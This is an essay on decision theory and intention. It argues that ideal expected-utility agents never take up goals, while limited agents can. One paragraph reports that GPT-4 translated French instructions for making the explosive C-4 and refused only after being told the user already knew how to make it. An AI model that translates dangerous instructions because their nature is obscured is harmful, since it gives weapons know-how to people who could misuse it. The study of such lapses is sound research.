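# Why ideal expected-utility agents never take up a goal and limited agents do

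## What would it mean for an agent to take up a goal?

Decision theory studies how an agent's choices ought to fit with what it believes and wants. An agent is anything that can deliberate and act, usually a person, though computer scientists apply the same theory to programs and robots. On the standard view, an agent's choice is fully determined by how likely it thinks each result is and how much it wants each one. The Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy's *Decision Theory* (2015) describes this as standard thinking but notes that not everyone accepts it.

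In ordinary talk, taking up a goal seems to be a further step beyond valuing it. People value far more than they ever pursue. Someone may think for years that it would be good to learn Portuguese before she takes it up. Then she buys a book, keeps Tuesday evenings free and turns down an invitation that clashes. Her opinion of Portuguese and her estimate of how hard it is need not have changed. The question is whether this step is real or whether "taking up a goal" is a loose way of talking about beliefs and values.

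### Expected utility

The orthodox theory of choice under uncertainty ranks acts by their expected utility. A utility is a number that measures how much the agent prefers an outcome. The expected utility of an act is the average of the utilities of its possible outcomes, each weighted by its probability if the agent performs the act:

EU(A) = Σ P(o given A) × U(o)

The sum runs over every outcome o. The agent should choose an act with the highest total. If several acts tie, it may choose any of them.

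The Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy's *Normative Theories of Rational Choice* illustrates the formula with a walker deciding whether to take an umbrella. The chance of rain is 0.6. Staying dry but encumbered has utility 5, getting wet has 0, and walking dry with free hands has 10. Taking the umbrella guarantees 5, and leaving it gives 0.6 × 0 + 0.4 × 10 = 4, so the walker should take it. If the three utilities are instead 4, 2 and 8, the outcomes are still ranked in the same order, but taking the umbrella scores 4 and leaving it scores 4.4. The right choice therefore depends on the sizes of the gaps between utilities as well as their order, and a theory that uses such numbers should include some account of where they come from.

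John von Neumann and Oskar Morgenstern gave the best-known account in 1944, which derives utilities from preferences between lotteries. A traveller might prefer Cardiff to Bangkok and Bangkok to Amsterdam. We can offer her a lottery between Cardiff and Amsterdam and adjust the odds until she likes it exactly as much as a sure trip to Bangkok. If that happens at a three-quarters chance of Cardiff, Bangkok has a utility of 0.75 on a scale where Amsterdam is 0 and Cardiff is 1. The zero and the unit are arbitrary, so 1 for Amsterdam, 4 for Bangkok and 5 for Cardiff would work equally well.

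This works only if her preferences hang together, and von Neumann and Morgenstern stated four conditions for that:

- Completeness: for any two lotteries, she prefers one or is indifferent between them.
- Transitivity: if she likes B at least as much as A, and C at least as much as B, she likes C at least as much as A.
- Continuity: if B falls between A and C in her ranking, some lottery between A and C is exactly as good to her as B.
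- Independence: if she likes B at least as much as A, she still does when each is mixed, at the same odds, with the same third prize.

They proved that a person's preferences meet these conditions exactly when there is a utility function for which she always prefers the lottery with the higher expected utility. This function is unique apart from the choice of zero and unit.

The odds of a lottery are given, but a mountaineer deciding whether to try for a summit must rely on her own opinion of the weather. Leonard Savage addressed cases like hers in 1954. He separated outcomes, which the agent cares about, from states of the world, which it cannot control, and treated an act as a rule that assigns an outcome to every state. Preferences between acts then reveal beliefs as well as desires. For example, someone who would rather stake a prize on heads than stake the same prize on tails must think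 heads more likely. Savage proved that if an agent's preferences between acts satisfy his six axioms, they fix a single probability function and, up to the choice of zero and unit, a single utility function, and the agent prefers whichever act has the higher expected utility. This requires the agent to rank every possible assignment of outcomes to states, including ones that no real act could produce, such as a walk in the rain whether or not it rains.

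It is easy to read too much into these theorems. Roy (2005), in *What does Game Theory have to do with Plans?*, is careful about the order of explanation: an outcome gets a high number because the agent prefers it, and the number does not cause the preference. Another reference article, also titled *Decision Theory*, makes the companion point that rational agents need only act as if they maximised expected utility. They need not do the sum, or even have the concept. Critics go further, and the Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy's entry on expected utility reports their objection that being describable by a utility function is different from having one, since a less flattering description may fit the same preferences. (Some hold that any behaviour whatever maximises some utility function, which would make the description very cheap.)

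So the theorems do not describe an agent's internal workings. An agent could satisfy every axiom and still keep a list of goals it has taken up. The list matters only if an entry on it could ever change what the agent does.

### Valuing, intending and acting for an outcome

One small example is enough for most of the argument. Suppose an agent is delivering a parcel and could also make a detour to post a friend's letter. On the agent's utility scale, the letter is worth 3 if it arrives and 0 if it does not. Once posted, it arrives with probability 0.8, so posting it has an expected value of 0.8 × 3 = 2.4 before accounting for the detour. The detour reduces utility by c, which covers the extra walking and any harm from delivering the parcel late. Getting the letter to its destination is a side goal, meaning an outcome the agent values in addition to its current task.

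Valuing the letter's arrival only means giving it positive utility, which an agent can do without ever trying to post the letter. *The Distinction between Desire and Intention* (Malle and Knobe, 2001) gives the example of someone who wants world peace but plans no steps towards it. It also describes Brian, who talks to his friends about marrying Lisa, writes about it in his diary and glows when the subject comes up. Lisa has plenty of evidence that he wants to propose, but she would like to know whether he has decided to.

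Malle and Knobe studied how ordinary speakers draw this distinction. In American newspapers and magazines, the verbs "intend", "plan" and "decide" concerned the subject's own conduct in 98% of cases, compared with 63% for "want", "wish" and "hope". They also asked 206 students to fill in missing verbs. When a woman reasoned from her need for money to buying high-risk stock, 89% chose an intention verb for the purchase. When buying the stock came at the start of her reasoning, before a worry about losing money, about 30% did. Speakers evidently treat a desire as an input to deliberation and an intention as its result. These findings are evidence about the concepts people use, and Malle and Knobe deliberately leave aside whether minds contain two such states.

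Here, an intention is a settled commitment to an action or outcome that guides later conduct and restricts later deliberation. Someone can have an intention before doing anything about it. The philosopher Donald Davidson called attention to this "pure intending", and the Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy's *Intention* (2009) gives the example of a reviewer who intends to write a book review but has yet to open the book. Intentions also have to be consistent with each other, but desires do not. In *Two Faces of Intention*, Bratman (1984) observes that he can rationally want both to play basketball today and to finish his paper today, even though he knows he cannot do both, but it would be irrational to intend both.

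Bratman, whose theory ties intentions to planning, concludes that intentions are mental states distinct from desires and beliefs. Others, including Sinhababu (2013) in *The Desire-Belief Account of Intention Explains Everything*, think desires and beliefs are enough to explain intention. If an intention is just a desire paired with a belief, nobody can acquire one without a change in their desires or beliefs. The dispute is therefore closely related to the question about goals, though settling what intentions are would not by itself show which agents need them.

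Acting for an outcome is different again, and it asks much less of an agent. Ward, MacDermott and colleagues (2024), in *The Reasons that Agents Act*, define it by a what-if. An agent performs an action in order to cause an outcome if, were some other action guaranteed to cause that outcome too, the other action would be just as good for the agent. Alice waters her plants so that they will grow; if they were certain to grow anyway, she would not bother. Bob burns down his garage for the insurance money and destroys Alice's car in the process. A guarantee that the car would be destroyed anyway would not stop him from lighting the fire, whereas a guarantee of the money would. So he acts for the money, and the car is a side effect. (Some cases need several outcomes taken together, and the full definition allows for that.)

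The same what-if test works for the letter. Suppose the agent is on its way to the post box, but would go straight on with the parcel if the letter were sure to arrive anyway. Then it is making the detour for the sake of the letter. Ward and colleagues call this the intention with which one acts, and distinguish it from intentions for the future. Their definition mentions only the agent's beliefs and utilities, so an agent can act purposefully for the letter without ever having taken it up as a goal. An observer can't tell whether it did just by watching it walk to the post box.

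### Goals and strategies

Computer scientists have defined "goal" in both of these ways. In *The Rationale behind the Concept of Goal* (2015), an agent ranks acceptable outcomes in chains, and its goal is the preferred desire in a chain. A program could derive such goals directly from the agent's preferences. Philip Cohen and Hector Levesque's "persistent goal", by contrast, is one the agent keeps over time until it believes the goal is achieved or out of reach. *Towards Responsible AI* (2025) uses that idea to measure commitment in machines, by checking whether an intention score stays high from some point on and falls only when the agent believes the goal is accomplished or no longer feasible.

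Only the second sort of goal can be "taken up" in any substantial sense. Goal adoption, then, is a change in an agent's internal state, other than a change in belief or utility, after which the agent acts and plans to bring about an outcome it already valued. A goal in this sense is an outcome the agent has adopted, although the term "side goal" also covers a candidate for adoption.

The natural alternative to an adopted goal is a strategy, a complete rule giving one action for every situation the agent could meet. As Roy explains, a strategy covers even the situations that following it would prevent. A strategy for the parcel round might direct the agent past the post box and still include an instruction for the street the agent would have reached by going straight on. Bratman notes that "plan" can mean either an abstract structure of this kind, which maps circumstances to actions, or a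 state of mind. An intention is a plan in the second sense.

Researchers often model a series of choices as a Markov decision process. The model lists the states the agent may be in, the actions available in each state, the probability that each action leads to each next state, and the reward for each step. The current state includes everything relevant, so the best action depends only on that state and not on how the agent got there. For the parcel round, the state might include the agent's location, the time, whether the letter is still in the bag and whether the road to the post box is open. A strategy in such a model is usually called a policy.

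### A test for goal adoption

Suppose two agents have the same beliefs and utilities and are in the same outside situation, but only one has taken up the letter as a goal. If that difference can make them act differently, taking up a goal is a real step. If it can't, the phrase adds nothing to a description of what an agent believes and values.

The difference may not show right away. Both agents may walk the same first mile, after which only one of them checks the collection times or turns down another errand that would take up the time needed for the detour.

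Adopting a goal usually brings new beliefs with it, so "the same beliefs" can't cover everything the agent believes. The household robot in van Zee, Doder and colleagues' *Intention as Commitment toward Time* (2020) stores its intentions separately from its beliefs. It has money for groceries or for cleaning equipment, but not for both. Once it adopts the intention to buy food, it also believes that it will be able to cook later. Van Zee and colleagues call beliefs that rest on the agent's own intentions weak, and all others strong. The test has to hold only the strong beliefs constant, because holding the weak ones constant too would rule out the change it is meant to detect.

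The two agents being compared must also have the same utilities. Suppose one would be ashamed to abandon the letter and the other would not. They may well act differently, but shame lowers an agent's utility as any other drawback does, so their utilities differ and the case is not evidence about adoption. A difference in conduct is not enough either, because two agents who are indifferent about the detour might happen to go different ways. The difference counts only if one of them settled the matter beforehand, in a way that continues to guide what it does. Bratman thinks people often do this, and that they sometimes settle on one of several options that are equally attractive given everything they want and believe.

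The result of the test may depend on the kind of agent being tested. An ideal agent has complete, consistent preferences and unlimited computation, and it always takes an option with the highest expected utility. As Roy explains, such an agent can represent any situation, however complicated, and calculate without using time or energy. The claim is that ideal agents fail the test. If two of them have the same beliefs, the same utilities and the same parcel round, and one has supposedly taken up the letter, that can make no difference to what it does.

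An agent is limited if computing, attending or planning takes it time or effort. People and all machines built so far are limited agents. The claim is that such agents can take up goals. Two of them may agree on what the letter is worth, how likely it is to arrive and how much trouble the detour is, yet only one goes to the post box, because only that one had taken up posting the letter as a goal.

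## Why does an ideal expected-utility agent never take up a goal?

An ideal agent's utility function covers every outcome it cares about, including outcomes unrelated to its current task. A side goal is one term in that function. The agent weighs that term in every choice, from the first one on, and picks the action that is best according to the whole function. It therefore doesn't need to take up the goal before acting on it. Even if the agent does nothing about the outcome, it has already considered it and found that acting on it wasn't worthwhile.

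### The calculation for the letter

Let D be the utility of delivering the parcel by the direct route. If the agent goes straight on, it gets D. If it makes the detour, it also gets the 2.4 that posting the letter is worth, and it pays c for the extra trouble:

EU(straight on) = D

EU(detour) = D + 2.4 − c

The detour is better exactly when c, the utility lost by making it, is below 2.4. Suppose roadworks at a crossing have pushed c up to 2.5. The agent goes straight on, since the detour would leave it 0.1 worse off. When the roadworks end, c falls to 2.3 and the detour would leave the agent 0.1 better off, so it turns towards the post box. Only c and the agent's belief about c have changed. The letter was worth 3 all along, and its chance of arriving was always 0.8, so the agent did not take up the letter as a goal when it turned, though an onlooker might think it did.

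With c still at 2.5, the agent would also make the detour if the chance of arrival rose above about 0.83 or the letter's value rose above 3.125. The first would change the agent's beliefs and the second its utilities, so neither would count as goal adoption.

As in a single choice, taking up a goal doesn't change which actions are best over a longer stretch, when the agent checks collection times or keeps an hour free. To show this, we can give the agent an internal marker that is on if it has taken up the letter as a goal and off if it hasn't. We model the round as a Markov decision process with a last step, and assume that the marker has no effect on the streets, the post or the agent's utilities. At the last step, each action brings the same reward whether the marker is on or off, so the same actions are best. One step earlier, each action again brings the same immediate reward, and it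 leads with the same probabilities to last-step situations whose value doesn't depend on the marker. The same actions are therefore best there too, and the same reasoning applies to every earlier step. The marker can affect the agent's choice only where actions tie for best.

If a marker affected the rewards, for instance through shame, the two agents would have different utilities, but the test for adoption requires their utilities to be the same.

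The letter can also affect the agent's choices long before the agent makes any move to post it. Suppose two streets lead to the parcel's address. From the southern street, the detour to post the letter always costs 2.5, so the agent won't make it. The northern street passes a footbridge that is open half the time. If the bridge is open, the detour costs only 1 and the agent gains 1.4 by making it. If it is shut, the detour costs 4 and the agent goes straight on. The chance of the shorter detour is worth 0.5 × 1.4 = 0.7, so the agent will take the northern street unless that street is worse for delivering the parcel by more than 0.7. It may then find the bridge shut and never post the letter. In that case the letter affected the choice of street although the agent never went near a post box, so it is hard to say when the agent would have taken up the goal of posting it.

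### An ideal agent's plans are strategies

Bratman's work on planning suggests an objection. People's plans seem to do things that beliefs and desires alone don't, and an ideal agent might need plans for the same reasons. Roy answers that, for each feature of plans in Bratman's theory, either a strategy already has it or an ideal agent has no use for it.

Human plans are incomplete because nobody has the time to settle every detail in advance. Someone may decide to go to Paris by train, for example, and leave the choice of seat for later. An ideal agent has no such limit and can settle them all. It gains nothing by leaving out instructions for streets it will never reach, because computing and storing them uses no scarce resources, and the shorter plan would give the same action everywhere it goes.

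Human plans also have a hierarchy, with general intentions at the top and more specific ones beneath. This lets people fill in details later, which an ideal agent doesn't need to do. The hierarchy may also reflect priorities, since general intentions tend to reflect deeper desires. Roy replies that utilities already include every consideration the agent has for or against an outcome. The agent on the parcel round needs no rule that parcels come before letters, because c already includes any harm from a late parcel.

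Bratman also requires plans to be consistent, in several ways:

- It must be possible to extend a partial plan with suitable means to its end. A strategy has no gaps, so it meets this requirement trivially.
- A plan must be workable if the agent's beliefs are true. An ideal agent never forgets a fact or miscalculates a consequence, so it never comes up with an unworkable strategy.
- The intentions within a plan must not conflict. In a fully detailed plan, a conflict would mean two different instructions for the same situation, and a strategy by definition gives only one.

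Intentions also filter options. Someone who intends to go to a concert doesn't consider dinner invitations for that evening. An agent with a complete strategy has no further deliberation to filter, so once it has chosen, Roy writes, it can switch on the "auto-pilot".

Stability is harder because a strategy is never reconsidered. Bratman thinks a good planner keeps an intention in ordinary circumstances but reconsiders it when something important comes up, and that someone who never reconsidered would be irrationally stubborn. Roy argues that this is not stubbornness in an ideal agent, because before starting, the agent has taken into account any information that could arrive. If the road to the post box might be shut, for example, the strategy includes an instruction for that case.

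This reply works only for news that the agent has thought of in advance. An agent that had never conceived of a postal strike would have no instruction for one and would have to think again when the strike began. Roy's ideal agents avoid this problem because they can represent any situation. That is a far stronger assumption than instant, effortless calculation, since an agent could calculate that way and still lack the idea of a strike.

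Roy shows that an ideal agent's strategy serves every function that its plans would serve. One could therefore say either that ideal agents have no plans or that each has a single enormous plan.

### Postulates for intentions

van Hees and Roy (2007), in *Intentions, Decisions and Rationality*, made the argument more exact by adding intentions to a standard model of choice. The model is a tree. At some points the agent chooses a branch, at others chance does, and every path ends in a payoff. To find the expected value of a plan, one starts from the payoffs and works back, averaging wherever chance decides and following the plan wherever the agent does.

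The agent comes to this tree with two kinds of intention. An outcome intention is a set of acceptable results, such as all those in which the agent is at a Bob Dylan concert. An action intention is a plan, which may be partial. Van Hees and Roy then impose these postulates:

- Consistent ends: the agent intends something, and never the impossible. If it intends A and intends B, it intends A and B together.
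- Consistent actions: the agent could carry out all its action intentions in a single run through the tree.
- Means and ends: at least one of the plans it intends is sure to lead to a result that satisfies all its outcome intentions.
- Full plans: an ideal agent's action intentions add up to a plan with an instruction for every choice it could face while following that plan.
- Fit with payoffs: if the agent does not intend some plan, it does not intend any plan with a lower expected value either.

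Under the postulate about means and ends, an agent can intend an outcome only if some plan guarantees it. Posting the letter gets it to its destination only 80% of the time, so no plan guarantees that it arrives. The agent can intend to post the letter, but it can't intend that the letter arrive. Van Hees and Roy accept this kind of consequence. They think it reasonable to say that someone intends to buy a lottery ticket, but much less reasonable to say that she intends to win.

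Given the postulates, exactly one plan agrees with all of the agent's action intentions, and that plan has the highest expected value. If the agent intended a full plan that was only second best, the fit with payoffs would require it to intend the best plan as well. But two different full plans give different instructions at some point, so the agent could not carry out both. The full plan it intends must therefore be a best one. The same plan also constrains the agent's outcome intentions, because the postulate about means and ends requires the results it intends to include everything the plan might lead to.

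When one plan is strictly better than all the others, the agent's beliefs and utilities determine which full plan it intends. Intentions make a difference only when several plans tie for best, in which case they single out one of them. Van Hees and Roy had found this effect for outcome intentions in an earlier paper. In *Thinking before Acting*, Roy (2008) shows that a similar result holds without assuming full plans. If an agent's partial intentions meet the other conditions, they are always compatible with at least one best plan.

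This is weaker support for the main argument than it may seem, because van Hees and Roy assume that intentions fit payoffs. They say themselves that the result is not at all surprising, since it is in essence what they assumed. They show that an agent can have intentions and still maximise expected value, and they identify the only case where those intentions are free to vary, but they do not independently show that rational intentions must follow payoffs.

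They also set aside intentions that have consequences of their own. The best-known example is Gregory Kavka's 1983 toxin puzzle. A billionaire offers you a million dollars if, at midnight tonight, you intend to drink a toxin tomorrow afternoon that will make you ill for a day. You don't have to drink it to be paid, and the money will be in your account before the time comes. Here the internal marker does affect the payoffs, because a brain scanner reads it. Van Hees and Roy point out that their model can't describe this case, since its agents arrive "already equipped" with intentions and never form any. If they add forming the intention as a possible move, the most profitable plan is to form it and then not drink. But they also think that anyone who plans to form an intention to drink must plan to drink, so the postulates contradict each other. The claim about ideal agents therefore covers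 only intentions that affect payoffs only through the actions they lead to, including the ordinary case of the letter, as long as nobody is paying the agent for its state of mind.

### Why an ideal agent may start late

An ideal agent can value something for a long time before acting on it, often because it is waiting for news. If it hears at noon that the post box is back in use, it sets off then, but its strategy already contained the instruction to post the letter if the box was in use. The agent has only learned which instruction applies. A gradual change can also make it act suddenly. The disutility of the detour might fall slowly all morning without affecting what the agent does, then abruptly change its route by dropping below 2.4.

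An ideal agent sometimes waits even when starting now would be worthwhile. Economists have studied this in investments that a firm can postpone but not undo. In *Irreversibility, Uncertainty, and Investment*, Pindyck (1990) describes a firm that can build a widget factory for $800. The factory would make one widget a year forever, at no running cost. A widget sells for $100 today. Next year the price will either rise to $150 or fall to $50, with equal probability, and then stay there. The firm discounts future money at 10% a year.

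If the firm builds now, it can expect revenue worth $1,100 today, for a gain of $300. It could instead wait a year and build only if the price goes up. It would lose the first year's sales, but it would avoid being stuck with a factory that makes $50 widgets:

Value of waiting = 0.5 × (−800/1.1 + 1,500) ≈ $386

The 1,500 is today's value of selling a $150 widget every year from next year on. Waiting is worth $86 more than building now, so the firm should wait, although it would build today if the choice were now or never. With these prices, waiting is better whenever the factory costs more than $642. The rule that a firm should invest whenever benefits exceed costs leaves out the value of waiting. *The Value of Waiting to Invest* (1982) made this point for investments whose costs and benefits both fluctuate.

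From the first day, this firm's best strategy was to wait a year and then build the factory if the price was $150. To an outsider, the firm seems to spend the year considering a factory and only then decide. But it valued the factory's profits throughout, and it waited because of their value.

The same reasoning qualifies the rule for the letter. The threshold of 2.4 is right if the agent has only one chance to make the detour. Suppose making the detour now would lower utility by 2.3, and making it in an hour would lower utility by either 1.3 or 3.3, with equal probability. Going now gains 0.1. Waiting gains 1.1 half the time and nothing otherwise, an average of 0.55. If waiting itself does not lower utility, the agent should ignore the letter for an hour, even though the detour is already worth making. It will then either set off promptly or never make the detour.

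An ideal agent may continue a project in circumstances where it would not have started one. Suppose that Pindyck's factory had cost only $600. The firm would build at once, and next year the price of widgets might fall to $50. At that price a factory is worth only $550, so no firm would build one. But this firm already has a factory, which costs nothing to run, so it keeps making widgets. Economists call this hysteresis, an effect that persists well after its cause has gone. Pindyck's example is foreign companies that were attracted to the United States market by a strong dollar and kept selling there after the dollar weakened.

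Such persistence requires no memory of having adopted a goal, though it looks like loyalty to one. Suppose the agent sets out for the post box expecting a total cost of 2.3. After incurring 1.5 of that, it finds a gate locked, and going on will now cost 2.0 more than turning back. The whole trip will cost 3.5, more than the 2.4 that posting the letter is worth. But the agent can't recover the 1.5, and 2.0 is less than 2.4, so it walks round the gate. If going on cost 2.5 more, it would turn back. Another agent at the gate for an unrelated reason, with the same letter and utilities, would do the same, because the first agent's past choices affect its decision only by putting it at the gate.

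### Reading intentions off a strategy

An observer can still work out what an ideal agent is trying to do. Ward and colleagues propose a what-if test for single actions, and the observer can apply it to a whole policy by checking whether some alternative policy would be at least as good if the outcome were guaranteed. With c at 2.3, such a guarantee would remove the detour's advantage of 0.1, so the agent is making the detour for the letter's sake.

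Ward and colleagues also give a version for observers who don't know the agent's utilities. The observer watches what the agent does, then guarantees the outcome and watches again. If the agent changes its policy, it intended the outcome. Ward and colleagues prove that this version agrees with the utility-based one if the agent would choose an optimal policy after any such change to its environment and departs from the alternative policy only for a strict gain.

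They apply the idea to programs trained to play CoinRun, a video game in which the player has to collect a coin, normally at the far right of the level. When other researchers put the coin directly in front of one program, it ran past the coin to the end of the level. Getting the coin was evidently not a sufficient reason for its policy, although it had seemed to be chasing coins in the normal game. A program trained with coins in many different places did change course for the coin. An observer can therefore distinguish the two programs' intentions without finding a moment in either run when the program took up a goal.

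The test can mislead if the guarantee changes more than the observer intends. Ward and colleagues asked the language model GPT-4 to translate French instructions for making the explosive C-4, and it did. When they added that the user already knew how to make C-4, it refused. GPT-4 may not have recognised what the text was until they mentioned C-4, but the test, taken at face value, would imply that it had translated the text to teach the user about explosives.

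*Analyzing Intentional Behavior in Autonomous Agents under Uncertainty* (2023) introduces an "intention-quotient" for agents in a Markov decision process, which measures how close an agent's policy comes to the best policy for reaching a given outcome. It also defines the scope of agency as the difference between the best and worst policies' chances of reaching that outcome. If the difference is small, the agent had little influence over the result, and its conduct is poor evidence of what it intended. On the parcel round, the letter has a 0.8 chance of arriving under the best policy and none under the worst, so the scope of agency is 0.8. The ideal agent follows the worst policy for the letter when c is 2.5 and the best one when c is 2.3.

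The two approaches can give different results. Suppose the agent could also send the letter by registered post, which is more reliable but costs more than the extra reliability is worth. An ideal agent would use ordinary post. It would still be making the detour to get the letter delivered, so it would pass Ward and colleagues' test, but its intention-quotient would be below the maximum because it had turned down a surer way of getting the letter delivered. The quotient is useful for judging how wholeheartedly an agent's conduct serves one outcome, and an ideal agent with several concerns seldom serves any of them wholeheartedly.

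On either approach, the agent can have no intention at ten o'clock of posting the letter and have one at eleven because c has fallen. Ward and colleagues' definition even covers intentions about the future. It applies to the choice of a whole policy, so it counts the agent's later decisions as committed along with its first one.

### Is choosing a strategy a way of taking up goals?

If nothing in an ideal agent corresponds to taking up a goal, the question of when it took up the letter seems ill-posed, because no such event happened. A natural reply is that an ideal agent has to choose a strategy, and choosing one might itself count as taking up the goals that the strategy serves.

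The founders of expected-utility theory described a single choice that settles all later ones. Savage, in a passage quoted by van Hees and Roy, imagines as an extreme idealisation that "a person has only one decision to make in his whole life", which is how to live. Von Neumann and Morgenstern went further and replaced the tree of successive choices with a list of strategies, from which each player picks one. According to the game theorist Roger Myerson, whom Roy also quotes, the players make all their substantive decisions at the beginning, and these are carried out mechanically during the rest of the game.

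The reply has some force, because choosing a strategy is a definite event and counts as a choice within the theory itself. The chosen strategy guides everything the agent does afterwards, and the agent never reopens it, which is much of what an intention is supposed to do. "Ill-posed" is therefore too strong. The question of when an ideal agent took up the letter can be answered by saying that it did so at the outset, together with everything else it would ever do.

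But the initial choice makes no difference to the agent's conduct, unless there are ties. One ideal agent might choose the best strategy at the outset, while another fixes nothing and works out the best action afresh at every corner. If the second agent found a better way to continue from some corner than the first agent's strategy provided, the first could have included that continuation in its strategy from the start. Since it had some chance of reaching the corner, this would have raised the strategy's expected value, so the original strategy would not have been the best one. The two agents must therefore do equally well from every corner they might reach, and where only one action is best they both take it. This assumes that their utilities stay the same and that they revise their beliefs in the standard way. So if choosing a strategy is a kind of adoption, an ideal agent could skip it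 without losing anything.

In *Minimalism about Intention*, Tenenbaum thinks that even for people, intentions should have a far more modest place in the theory of practical rationality, and that actions should have the main one. The comparison at the corner is a strong argument for a similar view of ideal agents. It doesn't carry over to people, who would find it exhausting to work everything out again at every corner.

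The initial choice also doesn't single out posting the letter. A strategy that leaves the letter in the bag whatever happens is just as settled as one that posts it, and comes from weighing the same values. In ordinary talk, taking up a goal separates the few outcomes that someone pursues from the many that she only values. A single choice covering all these outcomes can separate them only into those worth acting on and those not, which the utilities had already determined.

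Choosing a strategy also doesn't explain how anyone could start later. The woman in the earlier example valued knowing Portuguese for years before she bought a book one Tuesday. An ideal agent would have had no such period of merely valuing it, because her strategy would have dealt with Portuguese from the beginning. Her strategy might have been to start when her evenings became free or a course became cheap enough, in which case the change in her circumstances explains why she started. But if nothing relevant changed between Monday and Tuesday, including her beliefs and how much time she had left to use the language, then the same actions were best on both days. If starting was strictly better on Tuesday, it was strictly better on Monday too, and an ideal agent would already have bought the book.

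## Do ties, other people or open-ended projects force even an ideal agent to commit?

An ideal agent's beliefs and utilities determine what it does only when one course of action is best. If several are tied for best, something else has to break the tie, and an intention could do that. Other people may also give the agent a reason to commit, since they can plan around it more easily if they know what it will do. Some projects, such as writing a book, take so many small efforts that no single one seems worth making. None of these difficulties comes from limited computation, so unlimited computation does not remove them.

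### Ties

Buridan's ass is a hungry donkey that stands midway between two identical bundles of hay and starves because it has no reason to prefer either. Ulatowski's *Future Intentions, Plans, and the Problem of Buridan's Ass* describes the general problem, in which an agent can take only one of two options, has no preference between them, and would rather have one than none.

Under expected-utility theory, the ass should eat, because starving is worse than eating either bundle. It may eat whichever one it likes, but the theory gives no reason for going left or right. The philosophers Edna Ullmann-Margalit and Sidney Morgenbesser called selecting without such a reason picking, as opposed to choosing. On their definition, which Sunstein quotes in *Picking vs. Choosing*, a person chooses when differences in her preferences determine what she takes. *The Concept of Picking* argues that when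 her reasons run out, she has to fall back on some causal process unrelated to reasons. Shoppers pick when they take one of several identical soup cans. *What can we Learn from Buridan's Ass?* (2012) argues that it is perfectly reasonable to take an option without a sufficient reason for it.

Suppose the detour to post the letter has a disutility of exactly 2.4, so the agent on the parcel round is indifferent about making it. If the agent picks the detour and something inside it then keeps it heading for the post box, it has adopted a goal. An ideal agent can therefore adopt a goal when its options tie.

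An ideal agent that breaks a tie gains nothing by keeping to its pick. If two equally good post boxes stand 300 metres north and 300 metres south of a crossing, the agent might pick the northern one and walk 100 metres towards it. That box is now 200 metres away and the other is 400, so the tie is over, and an agent with no memory of its pick would carry on north too. If the routes to both boxes began along the same road, the agent could toss a coin at every lamp post on that stretch and change its mind each time without losing anything, because every step would have brought it equally close to both. Once switching has a disadvantage, that disadvantage gives the agent a reason to continue.

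There is an exception if the letter has no deadline and nothing is lost by waiting. Posting it tomorrow is then always exactly as good as posting it today, so an agent could pick "tomorrow" every day and never post it. A firm intention to post it on Friday would prevent this, but so would a deadline, because on the last day the agent would have to post the letter or lose its value. Any loss from waiting, however small, would also prevent it, because posting the letter today would then be better. The earlier argument about the agent's internal marker rules out this exception by assuming that the round has a last step.

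### Options that the agent cannot rank

An agent's preferences may also be incomplete, meaning that they do not rank some pairs of options, even as equally good. Suppose the agent could spend a free hour posting the letter or visiting a lonely neighbour, and prefers neither. If the two were equally good, any small improvement to the visit, such as a piece of cake, would make the visit better. If the agent still has no preference once the neighbour offers cake, its preferences do not rank the two. Tenenbaum (2023), in *Precis of rational powers in action*, gives the familiar example of choosing between reading 3,182 novels in a lifetime while barely doing one's job and reading 3,181 while doing it slightly better.

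Picking afresh can leave the agent worse off here. The agent starts out with a visit with cake and swaps it for posting the letter, which is permissible because it prefers neither. For the same reason, it may then swap posting the letter for a visit without cake, which is clearly worse than what it started with. It would have avoided this loss by keeping to its first pick. The loss can't happen in a true tie, because if posting the letter were exactly as good as the visit with cake, it would be better than the visit without cake, and the agent would refuse the second swap.

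It could also protect itself by remembering what it has given up. If it gave up the visit with cake, it should refuse the visit without cake, even though another agent with the same preferences and prospects but a different past may accept. Its past therefore matters in a way that the ideal agent's past did not at the locked gate.

So agents with incomplete preferences do have a use for commitment. Ideal agents have complete preferences by definition, so this doesn't show that they need to commit. But it does make the claim that they don't need to narrower than it looks, because being able to calculate doesn't guarantee complete preferences. An agent could instantly work out every consequence of two options and still have no preference between them.

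### Coordinating with other people

Ann and Ben want to meet, and each must go to either the café or the station without hearing from the other. Meeting at either place is worth 1 to each of them, and missing each other is worth 0. If both go to the same place, neither could do better by switching alone. Game theorists call such a pair of choices an equilibrium.

Let p be the probability Ann assigns to Ben going to the café. Going there has an expected utility of p for her, and going to the station has 1 − p, so she should go to the café if p is above a half. But she can't work out p just from knowing that Ben is rational, because his best action depends on where he expects her to go. Even if meeting at the café were worth 2 to both of them instead of 1, Ann should go to the station if p were below a third.

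Intentions might fill this gap. In *Intentions and plans in decision and game theory* (2008), van Hees and Roy note that rational choice theory refers explicitly to actions, strategies, information, outcomes and preferences, but not to intentions. Just as an intention can select one of several tied plans, it could select one of several equilibria. If Ann intends to go to the café and Ben knows this, his best action is to go there too. If Ann knows that he knows, going there is also her best action. In a related approach, *Intentions in Equilibrium* defines equilibria for the intentions of several agents together.

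Intentions can also prevent people from coordinating. Roy (2009), in *Intentions and interactive transformations of decision problems*, studies players who use their existing intentions to rule out options. Suppose Ann intends to meet at the café and Ben intends to meet at the station. She rules out the station, and he rules out the café. Each step is sensible by itself, but together they leave both players with no option that fits what they intended. Roy shows that this problem doesn't arise for an agent on its own. The conditions that prevent it require each player to take the others' intentions into account. An ideal agent wouldn't need such conditions if it kept both places as options and estimated where Ben would be.

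Ann might still benefit from being predictable, but that only requires Ben to believe correctly where she will go, whether he bases that belief on her intention, her habits or a message from her. If Ann can send messages, her strategy can include telling Ben she will be at the café. She has no motive to mislead him, since they both want to meet, and if he believes her, the café is her best choice too. Their beliefs and utilities then determine what they both do.

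The case is less clear if Ben can read Ann's mind. At first her two options tie. She settles on the café, he notices and sets off for it, and because she knows this, she now strictly prefers the café. Her belief about Ben has changed only because of her own intention, so she still passes the test for goal adoption, and the intention was useful. But it affected Ben directly, as a message would have, so it falls outside the argument about ideal agents, like the intention in the toxin puzzle. Other people can therefore give an ideal agent a reason to form an intention if they can detect it. Otherwise, the agent needs only strategies and beliefs.

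### Projects in which no single moment matters

In *Vague Projects and the Puzzle of the Self-Torturer*, Tenenbaum and Raffman describe a writer who is reading the newspaper. She considers reading another article but goes back to work on her book. Looking back, she knows that one more article would not have stopped her from finishing the book. But if she had put off writing every time she would rather have been doing something else, she would never have finished it.

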